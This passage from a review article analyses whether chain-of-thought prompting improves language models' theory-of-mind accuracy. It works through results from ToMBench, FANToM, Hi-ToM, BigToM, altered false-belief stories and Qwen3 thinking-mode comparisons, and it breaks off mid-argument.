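Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy in 22 of the 31 comparisons, but more than half of all the changes were smaller than five points. Xu and colleagues also found gains on some types of question and losses on others in OpenToM. Their results are not in this table because they are macro-F1 scores rather than accuracies.

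LLaMA 65B has the largest loss. Its low scores suggest that many outputs contained no answer the scoring program could read, so faulty reasoning about beliefs is probably not the main cause. With written reasoning, the model correctly answered what the character would do next in 31% of the true-belief versions and 19% of the false-belief versions. Random guessing would get about 50% of each, and a model that always chose the same answer would do badly on one version but well on the other. Unreadable outputs are also more likely because LLaMA 65B was not trained to follow instructions.

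GPT-3.5-Turbo's results vary most, from a loss of 7.0 points on BigToM to a gain of 26.6 on FANToM. The model often replied that a story did not contain enough information. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey counted most such replies as wrong and name them as the main reason for its low direct score. Written reasoning may help partly by getting the model to commit to an answer. On ToMBench, where both prompts require a choice even if information seems to be missing, the gain is only about one point. But a greater willingness to answer can't explain the loss on BigToM, where only the reasoning prompt ruled out such replies.

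On FANToM's first-order questions, GPT-4's score when answering directly fell from 63.8% in June 2023 to 49.1% in October, although the version label was the same. That drop is more than four times the effect of the chain-of-thought prompt in either month, so the two prompts can be safely compared only if both runs take place at about the same time.

On Hi-ToM, only GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain is clearly larger than chance, with a z of about 3 if the two runs are treated as separate samples. He and colleagues draw attention to the stories in which characters lie, where they report that the reasoning prompt lowered accuracy. Their figures support this for three models out of four:

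| Model | Effect without deception | Effect with deception |
|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 65B | +1.7 | −6.3 |
| Claude Instant | +3.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +7.0 | +9.0 |
| GPT-4 | +3.6 | −0.1 |

With 300 questions of each kind, even Guanaco's drop has a z-score of only −1.7, and the drops for Claude Instant and GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain on the deceptive stories has a z-score of 2.4. Because each story has five questions, the true uncertainty is larger than these z-scores reflect. Written reasoning may plausibly make models more susceptible to deceptive characters, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

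### Which questions gain

ToMBench allows the broadest comparison by type of question. Chen and colleagues conclude from it that chain-of-thought prompting "almost never improves" performance. That depends on how the questions are grouped. Averaged over the benchmark's eight tasks, only three of the ten models gain in English, and the mean effect is −2.1 points. Averaged over its six categories of ability, which also take in some questions outside the eight tasks, six models gain and the mean effect is +0.2. These are the ten-model averages by category, again in English:

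| Category | Questions | Direct | With reasoning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 290 | 34.0 | 40.8 | +6.8 |
| Intention | 340 | 58.7 | 59.0 | +0.3 |
| Non-literal communication | 748 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 0.0 |
| Emotion | 420 | 60.1 | 59.2 | −0.9 |
| Belief | 882 | 58.0 | 56.8 | −1.2 |
| Desire | 180 | 53.4 | 50.0 | −3.4 |

Belief is close to emotion in this table. It should be near the top if chain-of-thought helped with belief questions as it does with arithmetic, but not with questions about feelings. One likely reason it isn't is that ToMBench's belief stories are short, often with a single move, so the model has few updates to write down.

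The gain on knowledge, which covers what people can know given what they have seen or heard, looks larger than it is because the category gives its four abilities equal weight. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 9 or 10 points on three of them, which have only 90 questions in total, and lowered it by 2 points on the fourth, which has 200. If every question had equal weight, the gain would be under 2 points. One of the small sets is still relevant because its 40 questions test the "who saw what" step of a belief story, which perspective-taking prompts single out. They ask whether someone who could not perceive a thing knows about it, and average accuracy rose from 57% to 67%.

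Within the belief category, second-order questions were the only one of six types on which chain-of-thought prompting raised average accuracy. The average rose from 43.2% to 48.1% in English, with nine of the ten models improving, and from 47.3% to 50.4% in Chinese, with six improving. In English, accuracy fell by less than 2 points on first-order questions about an object's location and by about 3 points on questions about the contents of a mislabelled container. This fits the expectation that reasoning helps more when there is more to work out. But several models were close to the 25% chance level on the second-order questions when they answered directly, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

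On FANToM, written reasoning helped about equally with first-order and second-order questions, raising accuracy by 11.7 and 10.3 points respectively, averaged over the seven runs that Kim and colleagues report. Without it, most of the models already did better on second-order questions. In these conversations, a second-order question usually concerns the same missed exchange as the first-order question, so it doesn't add events to track.

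Models could also have made their large gains on FANToM's belief questions just by answering more readily that people don't know things, because these questions always concern the person who missed part of the conversation. Kim and colleagues found this kind of shift on the questions that ask for a list of everyone who knows a fact. With written reasoning, models wrongly included fewer people who had missed the information, but most models also left out more people who had heard it. On the yes-or-no versions, reasoning again reduced errors about people who had missed the information, but had no consistent effect on errors about people who had heard it.

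With chain-of-thought prompting, Llama 2 Chat 70B gained 14.5 points on first-order beliefs, but the share of characters for whom it answered every type of question correctly fell from 27.1% to 15.2%. GPT-4's June run improved on the same measure, from 53.2% to 59.2%, although it gained 2.1 points on first-order beliefs. Falcon 40B had the largest gain on first-order beliefs but did not answer every type of question correctly for any fact.

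The answer format matters too, though it's unclear from these studies how much. Kim and colleagues asked models the same belief questions in two-option and free-text formats, and the models scored much worse in free text. A low score with direct answering leaves more room for improvement, which may be one reason the gains are larger on FANToM than on ToMBench.

Chen and colleagues suggest that written steps fail to help when a model lacks a robust theory of mind, because the steps then don't match the way people reason. In their example, a girl called Nana is allowed to stay up late, but her mother tells her not to let her little brother know. The question is how Nana appears on the surface. GPT-4 chose "Happy" when it answered directly. With written reasoning, it noted the relevant fact, that Nana had a secret to keep, but set it aside because the story doesn't describe her reaction to it,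 and again chose "Happy". Chen and colleagues count both answers as wrong.

### What worked examples teach

Examples can raise scores even without any reasoning in them, and among these tests only BigToM measures by how much. Gandhi and colleagues ran each model with one solved example that gave just the answer, then again with the same example and its reasoning. In the example, monkeys tear a fisherman's net while he is away from his boat, and he still believes it is in good condition. The scores below are averages over the same three kinds of question as before.

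| Model | Direct | Reasoning, no example | Example with answer only | Example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.0 | 74.3 | 82.7 | 85.7 |
| Claude 2 | 47.0 | 60.3 | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| Claude v1.3 | 47.0 | 53.3 | 75.7 | 84.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 29.3 | 22.3 | 52.0 | 66.7 |
| davinci-003 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 35.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | 45.3 | 21.7 | 52.7 | 22.3 |

An example with only the answer raised the average of every model. For the top four, it accounts for between three-fifths and four-fifths of the total rise from the first column to the last. Comparing only those two columns would suggest that written reasoning adds about 14 points for GPT-4, but the gain is 3 points when both prompts include an example. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same comparison still gives a gain of almost 15 points, although a bare instruction to reason had lowered its score. The reasoned example did not consistently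 help the last two models, although Gandhi and colleagues describe its benefit as consistent. On questions about what the character will do, davinci-003 fell from 56% to 18% when the example included reasoning.

The example also taught the models which kind of option to choose. The fisherman's belief is false, so the correct option describes the original state of the net. This matters most in the hardest version of BigToM, where the model must infer a character's belief from the character's actions. The table shows accuracy on the true-belief and false-belief versions of those questions.

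| Model | Direct: true / false | Example with answer only: true / false | Example with reasoning: true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86 / 53 | 68 / 85 | 83 / 75 |
| Claude 2 | 75 / 50 | 45 / 89 | 61 / 92 |
| Claude v1.3 | 79 / 48 | 59 / 89 | 79 / 76 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55 / 45 | 55 / 65 | 86 / 51 |
| davinci-003 | 54 / 59 | 40 / 84 | 54 / 65 |
| LLaMA 65B | 56 / 53 | 53 / 69 | 25 / 66 |

After one false-belief example that gave only the answer, all six models did better on false beliefs and five did worse on true beliefs. GPT-4 gained 32 points on false beliefs and lost 18 on true beliefs, a loss that a test with only false-belief questions would have missed. When the example also included its reasoning, accuracy on true beliefs recovered for every model except LLaMA 65B. In this case, the written steps corrected part of the bias that the example had introduced.

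The much larger gains in Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey's study are harder to interpret, because no condition used examples that gave answers without reasoning. In one of the two worked examples, someone replaces Anne's lasagna with spaghetti after she leaves. In the other, a power cut melts some girls' ice cream while they sleep. With these examples and the words "Let's think step by step", accuracy rose from 79% to 100% for GPT-4, from 50% to 91% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 63% to 83% for davinci-003. People averaged 87% on the same stories. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the worked examples alone raised accuracy by 25 points, and the instruction alone raised it by 6.

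Gandhi and colleagues object that all the test questions need similar reasoning, so an example in the prompt may help a model so much that the test no longer measures theory of mind. They raise the same objection to their own benchmark, where a model can solve most items by copying the form of the example's reasoning.

Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey had considered this. Both examples follow the rule that someone who was absent doesn't know what happened. Some of the test stories need a different rule because the person comes back and sees the result. In one, campers go to their cooler after a bear has drunk the soda and find it empty, so a model that copied the rule about absence would answer incorrectly. Copying the answer "No", which is correct in both examples, wouldn't help much either, since the answer to about half of the 16 questions is "Yes".

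This reply is sound but incomplete, as the stories that left room for improvement often resembled the examples. Without help from the prompt, Davinci-003 got six stories wrong every time. In four of them, someone is away while something changes. The same is true of two of the four stories that GPT-4 usually got wrong.

Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey also tried worked examples that had nothing to do with beliefs, and these raised accuracy on the difficult stories too. One set, about outdated maps and photographs, is a poor control because a map drawn before the sea rose preserves an old state of affairs much as an absent person's belief does. The other set used everyday inferences, such as that a woman who takes her roommate's lunch by mistake leaves the roommate without one. The gain from those examples can't come from copying a rule about absence, so it is the best evidence in the study that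 the reasoning itself helped. However, it was measured on four stories for GPT-4 and six for davinci-003.

The small number of stories also limits the main result. Without help, GPT-4 averaged 16% on its four difficult stories, which accounts for its entire shortfall of 21 points. Its rise to 100% therefore comes from four stories that went from mostly wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all four would go the same way 12.5% of the time. The study reports a p-value below 0.001 because it treats the 20 repetitions as 20 participants. That result shows that the gain is repeatable on these 16 stories, but not whether it would carry over to new ones.

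Davinci-002 was the only model that none of the prompts helped. It was also the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's outputs to train it further. The three GPT-3.5 models have about 175B parameters each, so size does not explain the difference. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey suggest that RLHF may enable a model to use such prompts. However, only one model lacked RLHF, so any other difference in training could be responsible. RLHF is not a general requirement, since Mistral 7B Instruct gained on FANToM and its developers did not use RLHF.

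### Newer models

It is difficult to tell from recent prompt comparisons whether reasoning still helps less when characters lie and more when beliefs are nested. Saxena and colleagues include Hi-ToM in their 2026 tests, but the model never writes any steps in their chain-of-thought condition, as explained earlier. *Decompose-ToM* (2025) tests prompting methods on Hi-ToM and on FANToM's two-option belief questions, but it averages its Hi-ToM results over stories with and without deception, and its FANToM results over first- and second-order questions.

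The near-zero average effect on ToMBench agrees with what Sprague and colleagues found in 2024 for everyday social questions, using 14 models, several of them newer than those tested on ToMBench. Simple stories no longer show whether written reasoning helps with belief tracking. In 2023, GPT-4 already scored 97% on BigToM's basic belief questions when it answered directly, and 98% with written reasoning. A stronger model has almost no room to improve on these questions, regardless of whether reasoning helps it on longer stories.

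Current reasoning models write out their reasoning by default, so adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt may make no difference. To measure the effect of reasoning, an experimenter now has to suppress it in the direct condition.

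## Experiments that change the story

A model can pass a familiar belief story just by recognising it, so researchers test for this by changing a detail that should change the answer. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made eight small changes to two of those stories.

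In one original story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Ullman asked about each story in two ways, one that mentioned the belief explicitly ("She believes that the bag is full of") and one that left it implicit ("She loves eating", or "John will look for the cat in the"). GPT-3.5 answered without writing out any reasoning, and the table gives the probability it assigned to the bag's true contents or the cat's true location.

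| Change to the story | Belief named | Belief implicit |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 0% | 58% |
| Sam cannot read | 0% | 15% |
| A friend told Sam it is popcorn, and Sam believes the friend | 2% | 13% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 10% | 35% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | 0% | 2% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | 0% | 25% |
| Mark phones John about the move, and John believes him | 0% | 3% |
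| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 1% | 43% |

When asked directly what the character believed, GPT-3.5 gave the false-belief answer to all eight stories. This was wrong in seven because the character knows the truth or can see it, and in the eighth because Sam can't read the label and has no reason to expect chocolate. A model that had learned only that people in such stories are mistaken would make the same errors. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better on the implicit questions, though not always because of the change to the story. It already gave popcorn a 14% probability on the implicit question in the original popcorn story, so making Sam illiterate or adding a trusted friend made no difference. Its answers were also fragile, since typing two spaces instead of one before a sentence in the transparent-bag story made chocolate the likelier completion of "She loves eating".

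Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. A program that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised the small ones. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, where they used six tasks and found some ability, but ability that was "far from being robust". In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models go wrong. Their results suggest that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model that misses this inference could reason correctly about beliefs and still fail the task.

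If the missing inference is the problem, a prompt that makes the model write it down might help.

### Ten alterations, with and without written beliefs

In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote seven scenarios by hand, four with a mislabelled container and three with a moved object, and altered each in up to ten ways. The set has 1,088 questions, but the counts in the appendix imply that only 136 test the character's belief in the main story. The rest are controls, such as questions about what is really in the container or what an informed character believes.

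For chain-of-thought prompting, Nickel and colleagues told the models to write down the character's belief after every sentence of the story before answering, and gave them a worked example of the format. This is close to the one step per event that should help, according to the theory of serial depth. The researchers tested six open models from 2023 and 2024, with 33B to 132B parameters, and left out reasoning models because the structure of their traces is hard to control. The next section covers altered stories given to Claude and GPT-5.

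The percentages below are averages over the six models. The last column is the total number of correct answers from all six, calculated from the percentages and confidence intervals that Nickel and colleagues report.

| Alteration | Example | Direct | With reasoning | Effect | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy witness | A sister who usually lies names the contents | 36.1 | 61.1 | +25.0 | 26 → 43 of 70 |
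| None | Sweets in an opaque bag labelled "vegetables" | 67.2 | 89.6 | +22.4 | 55 → 72 of 80 |
| Irrelevant detail | Other objects stand next to the bottle | 66.7 | 78.6 | +11.9 | 56 → 66 of 84 |
| Another person's belief | The question is about someone else in the story | 71.5 | 77.1 | +5.6 | 56 → 60 of 78 |
| Transparent container | Esther can see the sweets | 38.9 | 43.5 | +4.6 | 32 → 36 of 83 |
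| Own label or filling | Charlie filled the box the day before | 45.9 | 50.4 | +4.5 | 37 → 40 of 80 |
| Past pattern | The bag has always held sweets | 50.8 | 51.9 | +1.1 | 35 → 36 of 69 |
| Uninformative label | Charlie cannot read | 35.4 | 27.1 | −8.3 | 17 → 13 of 48 |
| Changed preposition | The mangos are on the box, not in it | 32.9 | 24.2 | −8.8 | 19 → 14 of 58 |
| Automatic change | Green mangos turn red, which Charlie does not know | 55.7 | 43.6 | −12.1 | 30 → 23 of 54 |
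| Inference from sentiment | A gift comes from parents who know Esther's taste | 37.6 | 25.5 | −12.1 | 30 → 20 of 80 |
| All questions | | 49.9 | 53.8 | +3.9 | 393 → 423 of 784 |

Much of the overall gain of 3.9 points came from the familiar stories, which make up a tenth of the questions but 17 of the 30 extra correct answers. On the altered stories, the six models went from 338 to 351 correct out of 704, a gain of less than 2 points. Llama 3 70B accounts for ten of those 13 additional correct answers, while the older Llama 2 70B lost two. Written reasoning therefore widened the gap between familiar and altered stories. Accuracy on the familiar questions rose from 69% with direct answering to 90% with reasoning, while accuracy on the altered ones rose from 48% to 50%. No model scored above 50% on all ten kinds of alteration under either prompt.

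All six models gained when the story had an untrustworthy witness, but He and colleagues reported that three of four models did slightly worse on Hi-ToM stories with lies. The tasks differ, though, because the character in the new stories knows that the witness tends to lie, while in Hi-ToM the model must apply an artificial rule about who believes whom. Direct accuracy on the new stories was also only 36%, so the models had plenty of room to improve.

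The losses have received more attention than the evidence justifies. No model answered more than 14 false-belief questions of any one kind, and there were only eight for the uninformative label. Nickel and colleagues also dropped malformed outputs, which left Vicuna 33B, an early chat model, with 117 of its 136 questions and Yi 34B with only six on automatic change. One answer can therefore move a model's score on one kind of story by 7 to 17 points. The appendix gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect in each of the 66 combinations of model and story type. Six intervals lie entirely above zero, and none lies entirely below.

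Pooling the models helps a little. Treating the two prompts as separate samples gives a z of 3.4 for the familiar stories and 3.0 for the untrustworthy witness, but only −1.7 for sentiment and −1.4 for automatic change. Together, the four kinds with losses of 8 points or more fell from 96 to 70 correct out of 240, a z of −2.5. That would be fairly strong evidence if someone had named those four in advance, but they were grouped because they did worst. Four of the six models lost accuracy in each of them, but all six read the same few stories, so one confusing story could have lowered several models' scores at once.

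Dropping malformed outputs may also flatter the reasoning prompt. Someone who used it in practice would count an unreadable answer as a failure.

### Two stories, sentence by sentence

Nickel and colleagues marked the character's correct belief after every sentence, which shows what a model must do when given the reasoning prompt. In the familiar paper bag story, Esther's belief changes once, at the end.

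| Sentence, in short | What Esther believes is inside |
|---|---|
| Esther finds an opaque paper bag that is new to her | Unknown |
| It contains sweets, not vegetables | Unknown |
| Its label reads "vegetables" | Unknown |
| She does not open it | Unknown |
| She reads the label | Vegetables |

A model might wrongly write "sweets" after the second sentence, because the story has just stated it. The last sentence gives the model a chance to correct this, since reading a label is a plain reason to believe it. Yi 34B got six of the 14 familiar questions right when it answered directly and all 14 when it wrote out beliefs.

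The story of the gift box belongs to the "inference from sentiment" group, where written reasoning lowered the average.

| Sentence, in short | What Esther believes is inside |
|---|---|
| Esther finds an opaque gift box with a card | Unknown |
| She does not know what is in it | Unknown |
| She shakes it and notices small pieces, such as truffles or licorice | Unknown |
| She reads the card | Unknown |
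| The card is from her parents, who are sure she will like the present | Unknown |
| She once told them that she likes truffles and no other sweets | Truffles |
| The box contains licorice and no truffles | Truffles |
| She does not open it | Truffles |

The model has to infer Esther's belief from the rattle, the card and the old conversation about sweets, because no single sentence states it. The next sentence gives the true contents, which can mislead the model. On the questions in this group, Llama 2 70B fell from seven correct answers to three, and DBRX, the largest model, fell from four to one. Nickel and colleagues have no human scores for the altered stories, so it is unclear how many people would answer truffles.

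Nickel and colleagues suggest that written reasoning hurts when the answer depends on an early detail, such as the fact that a character can't read, because the model gives that detail less weight as the number of steps grows. This explanation fits the gift box example poorly, because the deciding fact comes in the sixth of eight sentences. The fact dates from early in Esther's life, but only its place in the text could affect how much weight the model gives it.

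Their own classification allows a broader test of this explanation. It lists six of the ten alterations as early modifiers: the uninformative label, the character's own label or filling, the past pattern, automatic change, the untrustworthy witness and inference from sentiment. If the explanation were right, written reasoning should lower accuracy across this group. It lowered average accuracy on three of the six and raised it on the other three, including the untrustworthy witness, which had the largest gain in the study. Across all six, direct answering and written reasoning each produced 175 correct answers out of 401.

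More steps don't seem harmful in themselves, either. When irrelevant detail made a story longer, written reasoning helped three models, harmed one and made no difference to two.

The format may also make the model commit too soon. In the mango example, one sentence states that mangos ripen and turn red, and only the next reveals that Charlie doesn't know this. A model that must record Charlie's belief after each sentence may write "red" and then keep it. This would be a special case of accumulating errors, in which the prompt makes the first error more likely. This is only a guess, but it could be checked against the sentence-by-sentence annotations, which would show where each failed answer first went wrong.

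### Right steps and right answers

If the written beliefs guide the answer, correct steps should accompany correct answers. Nickel and colleagues count a chain as correct if it lists the right beliefs in order and ends on the right one. It may skip repeats, so "unknown, vegetables" is correct for the paper bag, but "sweets, vegetables" is not, even though it ends on the right belief.

They measure the link between correct chains and correct answers with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. Suppose a model writes 50 correct chains and 50 faulty ones, and answers correctly after 40 of the correct chains and 20 of the faulty ones. Phi is then about 0.41.

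| Model | Phi |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.55 |
| DBRX | 0.49 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.43 |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.34 |
| Yi 34B | 0.31 |

Nickel and colleagues conclude that the models mostly follow their written reasoning, though Vicuna and Yi fall short of the 0.4 threshold the researchers set. A positive link is also partly built into the measure, because a correct chain must end on the correct belief, which is also the correct answer. A model that merely copies its last line will therefore produce a high phi even if the earlier lines did not affect the answer. Testing whether those lines matter would require changing them and checking whether the answer changes too.

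Mixtral is a different kind of exception because its accuracy rose under the reasoning prompt even on questions where its chain of thought was wrong, sometimes by more than on questions where the chain was right. Nickel and colleagues call this a placebo effect. The format of the prompt might help Mixtral regardless of what it writes. But the questions a model reasons about correctly are probably easier, so it may already answer many of them correctly without reasoning and have less room to improve. Splitting the results by the quality of the chain can't separate these explanations.

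Other results give the placebo reading some support. When the control questions are included, Mixtral gained 6.8 points overall (95% interval 3.1 to 10.6), while none of the other five models changed by more than 2.4 points. But Mixtral was the only model that lost accuracy on the familiar false-belief questions, so better tracking of false beliefs was not the main reason for its overall gain.

### The pull of the word "thinks"

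GPT-3.5's errors on Ullman's stories all favoured false beliefs, and newer models may have the same bias. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, looked for it in 17 open-weight models with up to 70B parameters. They used 192 items (12 scenarios in 16 versions each) from a set that Trott and colleagues published in 2023.

In one scenario, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed sees her do this in only half of the versions. Half of the versions end with "Ed thinks the keys are in the", and the rest with "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The story also varies which place it mentions last, so a model can't do well by always choosing that one. Kouwenhoven and colleagues didn't have the models write any reasoning, and took whichever of "hall" and "study" was more probable as the next word to be the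 answer.

Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The OLMo 2 family, whose developers have published its training data, shows how this happens. These are the scores of the four sizes at the end of pre-training, before any training to follow instructions:

| Question | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 29.2 | 56.2 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25.0 | 4.2 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
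| True belief, "thinks" | 75.0 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 35.4 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77.1 | 100.0 | 89.6 | 75.0 |
| Average of the four | 51.6 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 72.9 |

The 13B model's near-perfect score in the first row, above the 83% that people score on the false-belief items, is misleading on its own, as the third row shows. With "thinks" in the question, the model chose the keys' first place 94% of the time when Ed had missed the move and 81% of the time when he had watched it, a difference of only 13 points. With "goes to get", the difference was 44 points. The larger models do seem to register what the character saw, but the word "thinks" removes much of its effect on their answers.

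Larger models still score higher on the balanced average, but the gain is far smaller than the first row suggests. From 1B to 32B, the average rose by 21 points and the first row by 69.

The bias plausibly comes from ordinary language. People tend to say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" when Bo did go, while "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" often hints that Bo may not have gone. The text that models learn from therefore contains many passages where "thinks" describes a false belief. Adults show a milder form of the same effect, finding true-belief items slightly harder than false-belief ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore think the learned pattern interferes with whatever theory-of-mind ability the models have, and they don't treat the bias as proof that the models lack it.

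A search of OLMo 2's training data found none of the test items, so the models had not memorised these particular stories. But the data probably contained many other stories in the same style, and the bias could come from those as well as from the verb.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the verb's influence directly by changing the internal state of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. A model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers at each layer. They took pairs of items that differed only in their ending, "thinks" or "goes to get", and subtracted one list from the other. They averaged the differences over 11 scenarios to get a "think vector", which they added to or subtracted from the model's internal state while it answered items from the twelfth scenario. The vector had the most effect in layers 10 to 12.

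| Item | Adding the vector | Subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
| False belief, "thinks" | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| True belief, "goes to get" | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| True belief, "thinks" | Little change | Accuracy rises |

The account predicts most of these results. Adding the vector pushed "goes to get" items towards a false belief, and subtracting it undid part of the bias on "thinks" items. Unexpectedly, performance fell when Kouwenhoven and colleagues added the vector to false-belief items that already contained "thinks". The model was near the ceiling on those items, and they suggest that doubling the effect of "thinks" is simply disruptive. The vector also captures every other difference between the two endings, including that one describes a belief and the other an action. Adding verbs such as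 "believes" and "assumes", as they propose, would help to show how much of the effect is due to "thinks".

### Reasoning training without reasoning

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and versions trained to reason. Instruction training reduced the bias and raised scores on false-belief items with "goes to get", where base models did badly. Reasoning training made the bias stronger.

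These differences are in log-odds. Reasoning training produced a gain of 0.74 over base models on false-belief items with "thinks", enough to take a model from 50% to about 68%. The estimates for other items reduce this gain by 1.09 for false beliefs with "goes to get" and by 0.93 for true beliefs. If the terms add up in the usual way, reasoning training would take a base model from 50% to about 41% on false beliefs with "goes to get" and to about 45% on true beliefs with "thinks".

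The evidence for this is thin, because the sample has at most four reasoning models, from the OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families, and the intervals are wide (0.24 to 1.93 for the 1.09 estimate). These models also had to answer immediately, although they were trained to write a long trace first, so the result concerns how reasoning training affects a model's immediate answers.

This suggests a way written reasoning could go wrong. A trace about a belief story is likely to contain many sentences such as "Ed thinks the keys are in...". If the word "thinks" in a question makes the model more likely to predict a false belief, it might have the same effect in the model's own reasoning steps. That would raise accuracy on false-belief questions and lower it on true-belief ones.

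Nobody has shown this, and there is some evidence against it. A written trace can also contain "Ed watched Seana move the keys", which should have the opposite effect. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment on BigToM, adding reasoning to the worked example restored most models' accuracy on true beliefs. In three of the kinds of altered story that Nickel and colleagues used, the character plainly knows the truth, because the container is transparent, the object is on top of it, or the character filled or labelled it. Writing down a belief after every sentence of these stories barely changed the models' total, which went from 88 to 90 correct out of 221.

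A direct test would compare two kinds of trace on a balanced set like the one with Ed's keys. One would record what each character thinks, and the other only what each character saw. If the word "thinks" in a trace is harmful, models should do worse on true beliefs with the first kind.

### Why true-belief questions belong in every test

Experiments without true-belief controls can't show whether chain-of-thought prompting improves belief tracking or strengthens a habit of naming the object's original location. A useful measure is the share of answers naming the original location when the character missed the move, minus the share when the character saw it. A model that relies only on the habit scores zero.

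On the familiar stories in Nickel and colleagues' set, Llama 2, Vicuna, Yi and DBRX together gained 19 correct answers to the false-belief questions, but their overall figures imply that they lost seven on the controls for the same stories. A test without controls would have missed this loss, which is small relative to the number of control questions but more than a third of the apparent gain. The controls include questions about the facts as well as about informed characters, so the loss can't be attributed to true-belief questions alone.

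True-belief controls that ask only where Ed thinks the keys are can understate what a model has understood. "Ed thinks the keys are in the study" is an odd thing to say about someone who has just watched them being put there, and part of a model's failure may reflect that oddness. A false-belief question with the same verb can overstate the model's understanding. Half of the questions in Trott and colleagues' set ask through an action instead, which makes it possible to measure both distortions.

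## The same model with thinking on and off

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues used Hi-ToM, ToMATO and ToMBench to test two sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, alongside five other models. The table gives accuracy in percent and the chain-of-thought effect in percentage points.

| Test set | Qwen3-8B, off → on | Effect | Qwen3-32B, off → on | Effect |
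|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 55.8 → 48.1 | −7.7 | 58.6 → 68.0 | +9.4 |
| ToMATO | 70.5 → 64.8 | −5.7 | 73.2 → 71.4 | −1.8 |
| ToMBench | 67.4 → 72.9 | +5.5 | 75.4 → 77.5 | +2.1 |

On Hi-ToM, thinking hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one. Neither result looks like luck. If the two modes count as separate samples of 1,200 questions, z is −3.8 for the 8B model and 4.8 for the 32B model. The scores by order of belief, where order 0 asks where the object really is, show where the difference arises:

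| Order | Qwen3-8B, off → on | Effect | Qwen3-32B, off → on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6 → 85.0 | +0.4 | 97.1 → 100.0 | +2.9 |
| 1 | 66.7 → 67.9 | +1.2 | 62.9 → 77.5 | +14.6 |
| 2 | 52.9 → 42.1 | −10.8 | 54.6 → 60.0 | +5.4 |
| 3 | 37.9 → 24.6 | −13.3 | 37.9 → 57.9 | +20.0 |
| 4 | 36.7 → 20.8 | −15.8 | 40.4 → 44.6 | +4.2 |

Thinking lowers the 8B model's score more as the order of belief rises, as expected if the model makes many mistakes per step and higher-order questions need more steps. The pattern is similar on ToMATO, where thinking lowered the 8B model's average score across five kinds of mental state by 2.3 points on first-order questions and 8.8 on second-order ones.

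On the belief questions in ToMBench, however, thinking raised the same model's score from 65.6% to 83.3%. On these short stories, a step-by-step prompt had lowered the average of ten older models by about a point. So a small model can gain a lot from a long trace on belief questions, and any explanation of its loss on Hi-ToM has to be consistent with that gain.

### Pairs of different models

Gong and colleagues also compare DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o with OpenAI's o3. On Hi-ToM, R1 scores 14.5 points below V3 (54.9% against 69.4%), while o3 scores 14.0 points above GPT-4o (74.7% against 60.7%).

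Neither pair isolates the effect of the trace. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model but trained them differently afterwards, so R1 would probably give different answers from V3 even without a trace. OpenAI has not published the sizes or training data of GPT-4o and o3, and the two models may share little besides their developer. In a third pair, GPT-4o and o4-mini, the models probably also differ in size, and o4-mini, the reasoning model, scores 6.0 points lower.

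Gong and colleagues conclude from all the pairings that reasoning models have no clear advantage on theory of mind. This fairly describes the scores, but only the Qwen3 results directly show how writing a reasoning trace affects a given model.

### A baseline that probably contains reasoning

Gong and colleagues also tested a step-by-step prompt with thinking off. It raised DeepSeek-V3's score on Hi-ToM from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 52.5% to 64.7%. Both starting scores are lower than those reported for the same models in the main results, 69.4% and 58.6%.

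The paper does not explain the difference, but the main scores look like averages over two prompts, one with a request for steps and one without. The midpoint of 66.5 and 72.3 is 69.4, and the midpoint of 52.5 and 64.7 is 58.6. The size of the test set also fits this reading, since He and colleagues tested 600 Hi-ToM questions in 2023 and Saxena and colleagues count 1,200 in the version they use, which would be every question twice. The one full Hi-ToM prompt that Gong and colleagues print includes an instruction to analyse the question step by step before answering.

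If this inference is right, half of the "thinking off" answers in the tables above came after written reasoning. For Qwen3-32B the comparison would then look like this:

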